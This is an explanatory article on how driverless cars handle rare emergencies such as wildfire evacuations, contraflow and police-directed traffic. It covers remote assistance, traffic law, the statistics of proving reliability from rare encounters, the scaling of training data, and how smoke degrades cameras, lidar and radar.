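# Testing self-driving cars on rare emergencies: wildfire evacuations, contraflow and police-directed traffic

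## What a driverless car must do when an emergency changes the rules of the road

In a driverless car, a computer steers, brakes and accelerates, and nobody sits at the wheel. Several companies run such cars as taxis in American cities. One of them, Waymo, is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the company's fleet at 3,000 cars in February 2026, driving more than four million miles a week. Developers train and test driverless cars mostly in ordinary traffic, where the signals work, each lane has a fixed direction and the air is clear. A wildfire, a flood or a power cut can disrupt all of these conditions within minutes, and police officers may then direct traffic in ways that contradict the signs. Developers and regulators want to know how a car will behave in such an emergency before it encounters one.

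In a hypothetical case, a driverless taxi with one passenger is leaving a hill town on a two-lane road. Smoke from a grass fire lies across the road ahead. A power cut has left the traffic signal at the next junction dark. A police officer in a dust mask and a yellow vest stands in the middle of the junction, holds up a palm to stop the cross traffic, and waves the taxi into the left-hand lane, which normally brings cars into town. A few other cars are already driving out of town in that lane.

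A human driver would probably hesitate, look at the officer again, and go. The officer is directing traffic by hand, which is called manual traffic control, and the officer's directions override signals and signs. The left-hand lane is in contraflow, carrying traffic against its normal direction. The scene is out-of-distribution for the taxi's software, meaning that it is unlike the software's training data.

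### How the car drives, and what it takes for granted

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together drive the car. *Express Terms* (2026), a set of draft rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), lists what such a system has to do: steer, speed up and slow down, watch the road, detect and classify objects and events, respond to them, plan manoeuvres, and signal with lights and horn. The list does not include choosing the destination or waypoints. This exclusion matters when an officer sends the car down a different road, because that instruction changes both the next manoeuvre and the route.

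Engineers usually divide the work into stages, starting with the sensors. Cameras record colour and shape, lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and radar does the same with radio waves and also measures speed. Cameras and lidar need the air to be fairly clear.

Next, a neural network trained on labelled recordings detects the cars, people, cones and signals in the sensor data and assigns each one a class. This works well if everything that matters belongs to a familiar class and the class determines how the car should respond. An officer in the road breaks the second condition. The detector classes the officer as a pedestrian, and the usual response to a pedestrian is to avoid hitting them, but this one is also giving instructions. The dark signal is hard to handle for a different reason, since it has no lit lamp for the cameras to detect. The rule in the California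 DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* is to treat the junction as if it had stop signs on every side. A car that follows this rule will behave correctly until the officer starts directing traffic.

Then the system predicts where each moving thing will be over the next few seconds. Developers train prediction on recorded traffic, where nearly everyone keeps to the correct side of the road. A predictor that relies on lane direction may assume that cars leaving town in the left-hand lane are overtaking and about to pull back in, and make the taxi brake to leave them room.

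The planner uses all this to choose a path. It typically generates many candidate paths and scores them for safety, legality, progress and comfort. It heavily penalises driving into a lane against its direction, or rules it out altogether. That is appropriate on an ordinary day, but in an emergency the car has to do more than recognise the officer's gesture, because the gesture must also change how the planner scores the paths.

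These stages usually rely on a detailed map that the developer has made in advance, showing the position of every lane, stop line and signal and the direction in which each lane runs. Contraflow reverses traffic in some lanes without changing the pavement markings, so the direction stored in the map is wrong for those lanes.

Some developers train one large network to do several of these jobs at once. Much the same assumptions about normal traffic remain, but they come from the training recordings instead of from rules that an engineer can look up and edit.

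### The design limits and the safe stop

A driverless system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its developer built it for, including the area, types of road, speeds, weather and hours of the day. The California DMV also includes whether particular kinds of traffic or road features are present. A car can start a trip within these limits and end up outside them, for example when smoke drifts over the street.

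When that happens, or when something breaks, the system tries to reach a minimal risk condition. The California draft defines this as a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. This approach is sound in ordinary traffic, because a stopped car won't drive into anyone and other drivers can generally get around it.

Stopping can do real harm on an evacuation route, where traffic is dense, only one lane may be usable, and the people behind are fleeing. The case study *South Carolina Hurricane Evacuation Operations* reports that before Hurricane Floyd in September 1999, the drive from Charleston to Columbia on Interstate 26, normally two and a half hours, took 14 to 18 hours. Traffic peaked at 1,445 vehicles per lane per hour. At that rate, a taxi that stops for ten minutes in the only open lane holds up about 240 vehicles. It may also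 block fire engines and leave its own passenger in the path of the fire. The California definition addresses the risk of a crash, but in a fire the greater risk may be staying put.

### What remote assistance can add

Instead of driving on or stopping, a car can get help from a person. In remote assistance, people at a distance respond to requests from the car or suggest a path, but do not steer it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that the software sends a request, for instance to confirm which lane an unusual arrangement of cones is meant to close. An agent looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D rendering of what the system has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. The agent can then answer the question, mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, draw a path. The software checks this response against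 the sensor data and may reject it. In one of Waymo's illustrations, an agent guides a car through a private driveway, where its cars do not normally go, to let a truck out of a narrow street. So an agent can, at least sometimes, relax a restriction that the planner would otherwise follow.

People disagree about whether such an agent is really a driver. The California draft distinguishes a remote assistant, who gives information or advice and may revise the car's goals, from a remote driver, who brakes and steers in real time. Waymo says its service does not depend on remote drivers. The safety engineer Philip Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the company has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", though not ones with full control. Koopman's point has some force in the invented scene, because whoever confirms that the officer is genuine and that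 the oncoming lane is safe to enter has made the decision a driver would make.

For emergencies, the more serious limit is that the software has to request help. Waymo states that its assistants do not watch the cars continuously, so if the software misjudges a scene and does not detect its mistake, nobody is alerted. The assistants also depend on the car's cameras, so smoke that hides a police officer from the software will largely hide the officer from them too. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time, roughly one for every 43 cars. That is ample when cars need help one at a time, but may not be enough when a single event stops dozens of them.

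If advice fails, either Waymo's roadside crew or a police officer has to move the car manually. An officer who does this has to stop directing traffic to press a button on the steering wheel, reach a support specialist, have the car put into manual mode and drive it away.

### Who may override a signal

The law is fairly clear that an officer's wave can override a sign or signal. Under section 11-201 of the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model text on which American states can base their traffic laws, a driver must obey signs and signals "unless otherwise directed by a police officer". The National Committee on Uniform Traffic Control Devices reproduced the rules of the road from the code's last edition, published in 2000, in NCUTCD (2021). Section 21462 of the California Vehicle Code has nearly the same exception, but also covers directions from traffic officers and cases where a driver has to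 avoid a collision or meets some other emergency.

California gives its highway patrol wider powers. *The Objectives of Traffic Direction* (2019), a chapter of the California Highway Patrol's manual, quotes the provision that in a fire or other emergency patrol members "may direct traffic as conditions may require notwithstanding the provisions of this code". They can therefore lawfully send drivers the wrong way up a freeway. The highway patrol, the police and the sheriff's office may also close a highway because of smoke or fire, and drivers commit an offence if they cross a line of flares or cones that officers have set out.

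These provisions are harder to turn into software than to read because one section can override another. Section 11-301 of the model code tells drivers to keep to the right half of the road and lists exceptions, such as overtaking and passing an obstruction, but none covers an officer's direction. The duty to follow an officer into the left-hand lane comes from section 11-103, which forbids anyone to disobey the lawful order of an authorised person directing traffic. If an engineer coded each section separately, the car would refuse to follow the officer's direction unless section 11-103 took priority over all the others.

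The car also has to work out who is authorised to direct traffic. The model code lists police officers, firefighters, flaggers at highway works and uniformed adult crossing guards. Section 21100.3 of the California Vehicle Code covers people whom a local authority has appointed to regulate traffic, if they are wearing its official insignia. The duty to obey can therefore depend on a badge or vest seen at a distance, perhaps through smoke. A helpful neighbour who waves cars through a junction has no such authority, and a system that obeyed anyone who signalled would be easy to misdirect.

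### Contraflow, planned and improvised

States use contraflow when an evacuation would otherwise take too long. The Federal Highway Administration's *Disaster Recovery Reform Act Section 1209 (Contraflow Provision)* (2021) reports on interviews with transport officials in 12 states. The most common form is the planned full reversal, in which every inbound lane of a divided highway carries traffic outbound. Drivers reach the reversed side through a crossover in the median. At the far end, either the two streams take different roads or enough cars have already exited for the rest to merge.

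Georgia needed extensive preparation to reverse the eastbound lanes of Interstate 16 for Hurricane Irma in 2017. Planning began about four days before the storm winds arrived, and crews placed equipment two days before they arrived. A state trooper stood at every ramp gate to prevent wrong-way driving. The authorities closed all the eastbound exits at the same time, and helicopters and patrol cars checked the road for stray vehicles. The eastbound lanes opened to westbound traffic about 45 minutes after the final decision.

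Cones across the median, gates on the ramps, electronic message boards and officers guide human drivers through a planned reversal. In South Carolina, patrol cars have also led the column through the crossover. Alabama has signs that fold down for a reversal, and Louisiana has signs that normally stand edge-on to the road and turn 90 degrees to face the reversed traffic. Some places fix signs to the backs of other signs, where only drivers going the "wrong" way will see them, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Using Highways During Evacuation Operations for Events with Advance Notice*. This is probably the least difficult form of contraflow for a driverless car, because the state decides early enough for an operator to change the map or keep its cars away.

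Reversing a single lane is more delicate. South Carolina does it on ordinary main roads, with closely spaced cones between the reversed lane and the remaining inbound lane. Drivers coming out of side entrances may only turn right, into the normal flow, and join the outbound stream at the next signal. Police and ambulances can still get in, but the Federal Highway Administration points out that the risk of head-on crashes is higher. Drivers rely mainly on the cones to see where oncoming traffic begins, so a car that gets their position wrong by one lane will be facing that traffic.

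California mostly improvises contraflow. It has a general template but no standing plans for particular stretches of road, and it has used contraflow only for incidents that came without warning, which left no time to put out signs and barriers. During the 2018 Camp Fire, when cars leaving the town of Paradise were stuck in severe congestion, three highway patrol squads cleared State Route 99 and reversed it. Officers have even less in place when they improvise a turnaround. At one highway fire, they had drivers turn around where they were and go back along the same side of the road they had come up. In a turnaround, drivers have to follow an officer's arm signals and the cars in front, even though they are passing "wrong way" signs. At night they also see red reflections from the road surface, which the California DMV teaches learners to recognise as a sign that they are driving against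 traffic.

Such emergency traffic changes are uncommon. When federal interviewers called in 2019, Alabama had last reversed its lanes in 2005 and Mississippi in 2008, and Maryland had never done so. Florida had given up contraflow and opened road shoulders to traffic instead, partly because using the shoulders cut the number of officers needed to close ramps on Interstate 4 from 126 to two. Modern driverless cars' sensor recordings of reversed highways must therefore be very scarce.

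### The traffic break

In a traffic break, police slow a highway without using signs. One or more patrol cars join the road, switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, so the traffic behind must slow down and stay back. The Utah Highway Patrol's *Traffic Slow Downs* lists clearing debris, letting construction vehicles enter a busy road and protecting a visiting dignitary as reasons for a break. It usually lasts a minute or two. Drivers should slow down, keep behind the patrol car and wait until the officer turns off the lights or pulls aside. In ABC30's *Know the Road with the CHP*, a highway patrol sergeant describes the same manoeuvre in California, where it gives officers time to remove a hazard further on.

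Drivers can understand a traffic break without having heard of one by inferring what the officer wants. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a November 2026 article on the car site InsideEVs, Hogan recalls being confused by a first encounter but staying back, reasoning that an officer swerving with the lights on does not want drivers to race past. If the officer's intent is ignored, the scene is just a slow vehicle that has moved left and an empty right-hand lane. In ordinary traffic that would be a chance to overtake, and Hogan reports that a Waymo car tried to do so.

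### Missing the cue, misreading it, or having no way to act on it

An automated driving system can fail at the officer's wave for different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

A driverless car may miss an officer's signal because the smoke is too thick, a van blocks the view, or the officer is still too far away for the cameras to make out an arm. Better sensors and slower driving both help.

A driverless car may detect a cue but misread it. The Police Executive Research Forum's *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles and Policing* (2025), which draws on conversations with police officials in four cities, has a likely example from San Francisco. Deputy Chief Nicole Jones described a Waymo that stopped for a motorcycle officer who was holding traffic for a motorcade, then drove round the officer into the motorcade's lane. The car had presumably detected the officer, since it stopped, but it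 seems to have treated the officer as an obstacle it could pass once the way was clear. To correct this, the software would need examples of officers holding traffic, or some other way of learning what the gesture means, rather than a sharper camera.

The system may also read the cue correctly but be unable to act on it. The planner may forbid the oncoming lane, or the map may have no path through it. The car may also lack permission. Hogan asks what happens if the officer's detour leads onto a highway that the taxi is not allowed to use. Someone has to decide in advance which restrictions an officer's order may lift and who confirms the order, because more training data on gestures will not remove these obstacles.

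These failures can look identical to someone watching from the street. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told PERF that when officers shut streets the cars "freeze until they figure out what's going on". A frozen car may have missed the officer, mistaken a wave for a command to halt, or understood the wave but found every permitted path closed. If a test records only whether the car moved, the developer can't tell which of these problems to fix.

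## Statistical theory: why driving more miles does not cover rare emergencies

Even if a developer has a test that can tell these failures apart, and the car has followed the officer correctly in every trial so far, the developer must still decide how many correct trials are enough. A large fleet collects plenty of trials of common situations just by driving, but at today's mileage, collecting enough trials of freeway contraflow could take more than a century.

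### How many clean encounters it takes

Let p be the probability that the car fails in one encounter with a particular kind of emergency. If the encounters are independent, the probability of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A long run without failures is improbable when p is large, so such a run is evidence that p is small. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would have given the run less than a 5% chance. The largest value they cannot rule out is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, which solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05.

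Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n. The exact calculation for a 1% failure rate is ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.07, so a developer needs 299 encounters without a failure to show that the rate is under 1%.

A 1% standard is lenient for a car carrying people away from a fire, and showing a failure rate under 0.1% takes 2,995 encounters. These counts assume the car never fails. If it fails once, the developer needs 473 encounters to support the 1% claim. If engineers then change the software to fix the fault, the earlier encounters tested different software, and a strict statistician would restart the count.

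A few successes are weak evidence that the software is reliable. After three encounters without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 63%. Three taxis could therefore get through an emergency without trouble even if their software fails more often than it succeeds.

### How long a fleet would wait

If freeway contraflow occurred once per 100 million miles, an invented rate, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would encounter it once every 25 weeks. Collecting 299 encounters would take 7,475 weeks, or about 144 years.

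The hypothetical fleet is about the size of a real one. Waymo reported 220.6 million driverless miles across five metropolitan areas through March 2026, and 271.3 million for the same areas by the end of June. That is 50.7 million miles in 13 weeks, or 3.9 million a week. At that pace, the wait would be about 147 years. The table repeats the calculation for other rates, all hypothetical.

| Invented rate of encounters | Miles needed for 299 encounters | Time at 3.9 million miles a week |
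| --- | --- | --- |
| One per 100,000 miles | 29.9 million | 8 weeks |
| One per million miles | 299 million | 18 months |
| One per 10 million miles | 2.99 billion | 15 years |
| One per 100 million miles | 29.9 billion | 147 years |

So the answer depends heavily on the kind of emergency, and also on how fast the fleet's mileage grows. If yearly mileage doubled every year from its present level, the fleet would encounter its 299th contraflow in a little over seven years. That is the best case for relying on miles, and such growth is not absurd for a company that is expanding quickly.

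There are reasons to doubt it, though. The developer would replace the software many times in seven years, so the 299 encounters would be spread over many versions. Most of the current miles also come from surface streets, where a car can't meet a freeway contraflow. Waymo's safety comparison covers surface streets because the company has driven too little on freeways to compare them separately. A sensible operator will also keep its cars away from planned lane reversals, which protects passengers but leaves the developer with no encounters to count.

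### Fifty cars in one evacuation

The table treats every encounter as an independent trial, but emergencies tend to involve many cars at once. If a wildfire forces a town to evacuate where a company runs 50 taxis, all 50 may reach the same reversed highway within an hour or two. They use the same software and map, drive through the same smoke, and take directions from the same few officers. If the first car handles the situation, the others probably will too, so their success adds little information.

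Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They correct for it with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r. For self-driving cars, m is the number of encounters in each event, and r is the correlation between their outcomes, which is 0 if the cars' results are unrelated and 1 if the cars always succeed or fail together. Dividing the number of encounters by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent encounters.

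With m = 50 and r = 0.5, both invented, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. Three hundred encounters without a failure, from six evacuations, give about as much information as 12 independent ones, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 22% instead of 1%. The fleet would need about 7,600 encounters, from some 150 separate evacuations, to match 299 independent ones. If the average rate stayed at one encounter per 100 million miles, this would take more than 3,700 years instead of 147.

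The correction is rough because the design effect describes the variance of an average, and a run with no failures is an extreme case. The value of r is also a guess. It may well be higher than 0.5 for a driverless fleet, since every car runs the same software and has the same faults. Fifty human drivers would face the same smoke and the same officer, but each would make a separate judgement.

Clustering is less of a problem when the aim is to find faults. One evacuation with 50 cars can expose a serious error on the first day, and the recordings will show it from 50 positions.

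### From *Driving to Safety* to the curse of rarity

Researchers first applied this reasoning to crashes in general. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Americans were then dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Under the zero-failure formula, with each mile as a trial, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. This would take 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

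Google's fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, would have passed 275 million in early July 2026 at its recent pace, so distances that looked out of reach ten years ago no longer do. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock also found that a few million miles could be enough to show acceptable rates of injuries and ordinary crashes if the cars performed perfectly, because those events are much more common. The mileage needed depends on how rare the event is, and contraflow is probably rarer than fatal crashes, at least for a fleet that works mainly in cities.

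A reasonable objection to Kalra and Paddock's method, made by a contributor to a system-safety mailing list in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message about the contributor's own research, is that it ignores everything except the miles. Engineers take precautions when they build a driverless car, so the useful question is how much driving adds to the confidence they already had. In an invented example, a car's failure rate in contraflow is either 0.5% or 20%, and engineers think the two equally likely. Ten encounters without a failure raise their confidence in the lower rate from 50% to 90%. If good simulation results had already made them 90% confident, the same ten encounters would take them to 99%. But if the alternative to 0.5% is 2%, ten encounters without a failure move them only from 50% to 54%. Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the driving needed to tell a competent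 car from a hopeless one, but it helps much less in telling a very good car from a good one. The contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Philip Koopman (2018) compared how well testing discovers faults in two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the developer tests it for a billion miles and fixes every fault that turns up. In the first world there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The developer sees each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. In the second world there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing reveals only about 1% of them, and after the repairs the car goes 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

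The two worlds have the same failure rate at the start of testing. Koopman calls the second a heavy-tailed distribution and warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them. The car would also need some way to detect that it had met something new.

Contraflow fits this argument only partly, because engineers already know about it and can build a test for it. The heavy tail consists more of variants of contraflow, which may combine familiar elements in new ways. For example, an officer might wear a dust mask instead of a uniform hat, flares might mark a reversal instead of cones, or a turnaround might take place on a road whose signal has lost power.

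Liu and Feng (2024) moved the argument from testing to learning in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. They think the shape of the distribution matters less than the rarity of dangerous events combined with the enormous variety of driving scenes. A neural network learns through many small adjustments. At each step, the training software calculates how changing each parameter would affect the score on every example in a batch. The average of these results is an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network.

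Liu and Feng divide driving data into rare critical events and ordinary examples, and assume that the ordinary examples contribute zero to the gradient on average. The ordinary examples then add only noise to the gradient estimate. If contributions from both kinds of example also have the same typical size, and rare events make up 10^−r of the data, an estimate that counts every example has at least 10^r times the variance of one that counts only the contributions of rare events. If one example in a million is critical, r is 6 and the variance is at least a million times larger. Liu and Feng say that imbalances in driving data often exceed a million to one, while the usual methods for rebalancing data cope with less than a thousand to one.

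The assumptions are strong, and Liu and Feng expect the second to hold mainly at the start of training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. The theorem also points to a remedy, which is to find the rare events and train on them. But in an earlier version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng noted that crashes alone are not enough, because the network also needs near misses. For contraflow, this presumably means recordings of cars that followed the officer correctly as well as of cars that froze.

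### When ordinary driving teaches the opposite rule

Liu and Feng's first assumption is probably too optimistic when an officer is directing traffic, because ordinary recordings consistently train the network to do the wrong thing rather than just adding noise.

A network that has never seen a moose on the road can still respond correctly, because it has learned from dogs and deer to slow down and avoid the animal. In contraflow, ordinary experience misleads the network, because nearly everything it has learned from normal freeways implies that a car facing the backs of the signs is in the wrong lane and should get out. Good ordinary training may even make the network more confident in this wrong answer. The same problem arises when an officer waves cars through a red light.

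Suppose a training set contains a million approaches to a red light, and in ten of them an officer waves the car through. A network that ignores officers completely will match the human driver in 999,990 cases, so it is 99.999% accurate even though it is wrong every time an officer overrides the light. Learning the exception would improve its average score by a thousandth of a percentage point, so training does very little to correct the error.

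Showing the network the ten examples more often, or giving them more weight, can teach it to follow officers' directions, but can also make it run red lights when no officer is present. Suppose the reweighted network obeys all ten officers but mistakes an ordinary pedestrian for an officer at one red light in 10,000. Over the same million approaches, the car will wrongly run about 100 red lights. The exception is safe to teach only if the network can recognise an officer's direction with very few false alarms.

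Cleaning the data can make the shortage worse. In ordinary traffic, most cars that cross on red or drive against the lane arrows are breaking the law, so a developer has good reason to keep the network from imitating them. But a filter that checks only the traffic light and the lane direction would also remove examples of cars that an officer had directed through.

A network can in principle learn both the rule and its exception, but only if some feature distinguishes the two situations, and that feature may be small. Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole stands in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. The person, the pole and the sign are all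 common in training data, and only their combination changes what the car should do. Koopman therefore defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however familiar it is to people. The US regulator, by contrast, has stated that emergency scenes are not edge cases.

Other parts of the system besides the learned network also contain the ordinary rule. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Another program, the Critic, checks driving on the road and in simulation for undesirable behaviour, including breaches of traffic law. If the main network learned to follow an officer into the left-hand lane, the checking layer and the Critic would both need the same exception. Otherwise, the checking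 layer would block the path and the Critic would report a correct manoeuvre as a fault.

### What more data buys

Driving models improve with more data. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) describes models trained on 447,000 hours of driving to predict how road users will move and to plan the car's own path. Performance improved as a power law of training compute, so each doubling of compute cut the error by roughly the same proportion. Results in interactive simulation also improved, which suggests that the gains carry over to driving.

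Baniodeh and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, the best language model is about 50 times larger than the best driving model, which is trained on more examples. They suspect this is partly because driving models need more data to capture less common kinds of driving, and they suggest that developers may have to collect more data or sample it better.

The 447,000 hours of data cover 5.6 million miles. At the hypothetical rate of one contraflow per 100 million miles, a data set of that size has about a 5% chance of containing one. The data include construction zones, road closures and encounters with emergency vehicles. All of the data come from human safety drivers, so if an officer waved at a car, a human probably responded.

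In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a study led by the chip maker NVIDIA, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained networks that turn camera images directly into a path, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. The driving was mostly ordinary, with the car keeping its lane in 91.8% of the data, turning in 5.2% and changing lanes in 3%. In a power law, the error is proportional to x^c, where x is the amount of data and c is a negative number. If c were −0.2, an invented value, halving the error would take 32 times as much data. This is the average error, which with these proportions depends mostly on how well the network keeps its lane, so it could fall smoothly even if the network got every reversed lane wrong.

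The design of the planner also affects how much extra data helps. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compared planners that output a single best path with diffusion planners, which can represent several plausible paths. The single-path planners did slightly better with little data, but their gains shrank as the data grew. The diffusion planners kept improving at a steady rate with each doubling, up to the largest data set. This may matter at a junction where an officer is directing traffic, because going and waiting are both plausible there and a planner limited to one answer will tend to give the more common one.

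Choosing data well seems to help more than adding more of it. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, which found that adding rare scenarios worked better than adding scenarios at random. Developers now publish collections of rare scenarios. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo data set, contains 4,021 recordings, about 12 hours, of difficult situations of kinds that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. At 0.03%, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would still drive 1,200 of those miles in such situations. Contraflow is probably rarer by several orders of magnitude.

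Generated scenes can supplement real ones. *OpenLongTail* (2026) trained a driving model with extra generated scenes of rare events and tested it in a simulator on four kinds of event: work zones, complex junctions, cyclists and uncommon vehicles. With two of the training mixtures, the model scored about 0.95 in work zones but only about 0.7 at complex junctions, where it collided in 12.5% of runs. Progress on one kind of rare scene evidently doesn't guarantee progress on another, and none of the four kinds required the car to handle the reversal of a normal traffic rule.

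### The case for large fleets and models that generalise

The best counterargument is that fleets have grown. Waymo says its cars now encounter one-in-a-million events every week. It adds that challenging situations happen regularly at its scale, and that its crash rates would be higher if its cars could not handle many of them.

This reply is right for some emergencies. If a fleet meets an officer directing traffic once per 100,000 miles (the top line of the table), it will collect 299 encounters in about eight weeks. These will be spread across many junctions and days, so clustering matters much less. If the developer records each encounter and judges the car's response, miles can provide good evidence about ordinary officer-directed junctions. They can't provide it for freeway contraflow, and a total mileage figure doesn't separate the two.

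Waymo's own examples of challenging situations are a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car and a driver who runs a red light. Both are dangerous, but the car has practised the correct response, which is to brake or steer away. How it handles them is little evidence of whether it will cross a red light when an officer tells it to. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the service spreads to 15 American cities, the cars keep meeting situations they have not been prepared for.

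A car may also be able to handle contraflow without having seen it before. Most human drivers haven't seen it either, and they manage. Liu and Feng list better generalisation and reasoning as one of three ways to overcome the curse of rarity, along with making better use of rare data and making dangerous events less frequent. They point out that people learn to drive in under 100 hours. A car may already have used the opposite lane to pass a parked lorry, followed cones across a centre line at roadworks, or waited for a flagger, and it can draw on that experience. Waymo is also using models trained on both images and text to work out what an officer's hand signals mean in context.

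Driving models can generalise to rare scenes, but still only to a limited extent. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) tested six published models on unusual scenes without first training them on those scenes. Three of the models reason about the scene before choosing a path. The best of these, Alpamayo 1.5, had a mean score of 4.69, against 3.52 for the best conventional model. But scores between 3 and 5 correspond to driving at the wrong speed or neglecting an instruction, and the second of these is the failure at issue here. Another reasoning model, AutoVLA, scored only 3.13, below both of the conventional models that plan directly from sensor data.

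Retraining after a failure may not fix the problem. Koopman cites a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that when a network is trained as a single unit, it is hard to work out which new examples will remove an unwanted behavior. He expects generated training data to help but not to solve the problem.

Even if a model generalises well, its developer still needs proof. The model might handle its first contraflow perfectly, but the developer would have only one clean encounter, and from that alone the upper limit on the failure rate is 95%. Success in related situations can justify more confidence, if someone has tested how well it predicts success in contraflow. Simulated and staged encounters can also supply the missing trials, and importance sampling can correct for their being more frequent than in real traffic.

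### What overall crash rates can show

Waymo's crash record is good. Up to June 2026, Waymo counted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less common. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, analysed about 50 million earlier miles and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that drivers must report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

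These results are evidence that the cars have some skills they also need in an emergency, such as detecting people and avoiding them. The results are also relevant to whether driverless taxis do more good than harm. A fleet that prevents hundreds of injury crashes a year could fail badly in an occasional evacuation and still make the public safer overall.

But they are nearly useless for detecting such a failure, because rare events barely affect an average. At the invented rate of one contraflow per 100 million miles, if every encounter ended in an injury crash, that would add 0.01 crashes per million miles and raise Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.68. The reduction compared with human drivers would still round to 82%.

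The institute's study shows on a larger scale that an average can hide an exception. Waymo's rate was lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, but higher in Austin. Waymo's own later figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, so the result seems to depend on the period and the kind of crash. A situation that takes up one minute of driving a year can certainly differ from the overall figure as much as a whole city does.

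Crash counts also leave out much of the harm that a driverless car can do in an evacuation. Waymo includes crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but its comparison with human drivers excludes any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a Waymo taxi blocked the only open lane, the comparison would not count a resulting collision further back, a fire engine that arrived late, or a family that could not get out of the smoke. The published rates also pool many software releases, so they describe the average of past versions rather than the current one.

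Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a net reduction in harm is only a starting point. Koopman and Widen set out conditions that a safe vehicle should also meet, including not shifting risk onto vulnerable people and not driving in a way that would count as negligent in a human. By those standards, a car that ignored an officer during an evacuation could be unacceptable even if its fleet had an excellent average safety record. To judge that, a regulator would need to know how many emergencies of each kind the cars had met, in how many separate events, with which software, and how often they had done what the officer asked.

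## Sensor experiments: what smoke does to cameras, lidar and radar

Because fleets meet so few evacuations, researchers have to study parts of an emergency separately, and smoke is one of the easier parts to reproduce. They can fill a chamber or tunnel with it, set up targets at known distances and measure how far away each sensor can detect them. These experiments can show whether a car would detect an officer directing traffic and how slowly it would have to drive, but not whether it would follow the officer's directions.

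### Why smoke blocks light but not radar

Smoke particles weaken a beam of light by scattering some of it and absorbing some. The combined loss is called extinction. How strongly a particle scatters light depends on its size compared with the wavelength. Most particles in wood smoke are less than a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across. Visible light has wavelengths of 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres, and most car lidars use 0.905 or 1.55 micrometres. These wavelengths are all close enough to the particle size for strong scattering.

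A 77-gigahertz car radar has a wavelength of about four millimetres, thousands of times the size of smoke particles. When particles are much smaller than the wavelength, scattering is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the wavelength and absorption is roughly inversely proportional to the wavelength, so the radar waves mostly pass through.

Thermal cameras lie in between, detecting the heat that objects give off at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. *SmokeSeer* (2025), which reconstructs smoke-covered scenes from thermal and colour images, treats scattering at these wavelengths as negligible. The exception is smoke very close to the fire, which is hot enough to glow in the thermal image.

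### From visibility to range and speed

Lidar light crosses the smoke twice, on the way out and on the way back. The power that returns from a target is proportional to exp(−2aR)/R², where R is the range and a is the extinction coefficient, which measures how quickly the smoke weakens the beam. The exponential term is the effect of the smoke, while the 1/R² factor arises because the returning light spreads out, which also happens in clear air.

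We can estimate a from visibility. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a specification from the British standards body BSI, defines the meteorological optical range as the distance over which air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. If that distance is V, then exp(−aV) = 0.05, so a is about 3/V. With 50 m visibility, a is about 0.06 per metre.

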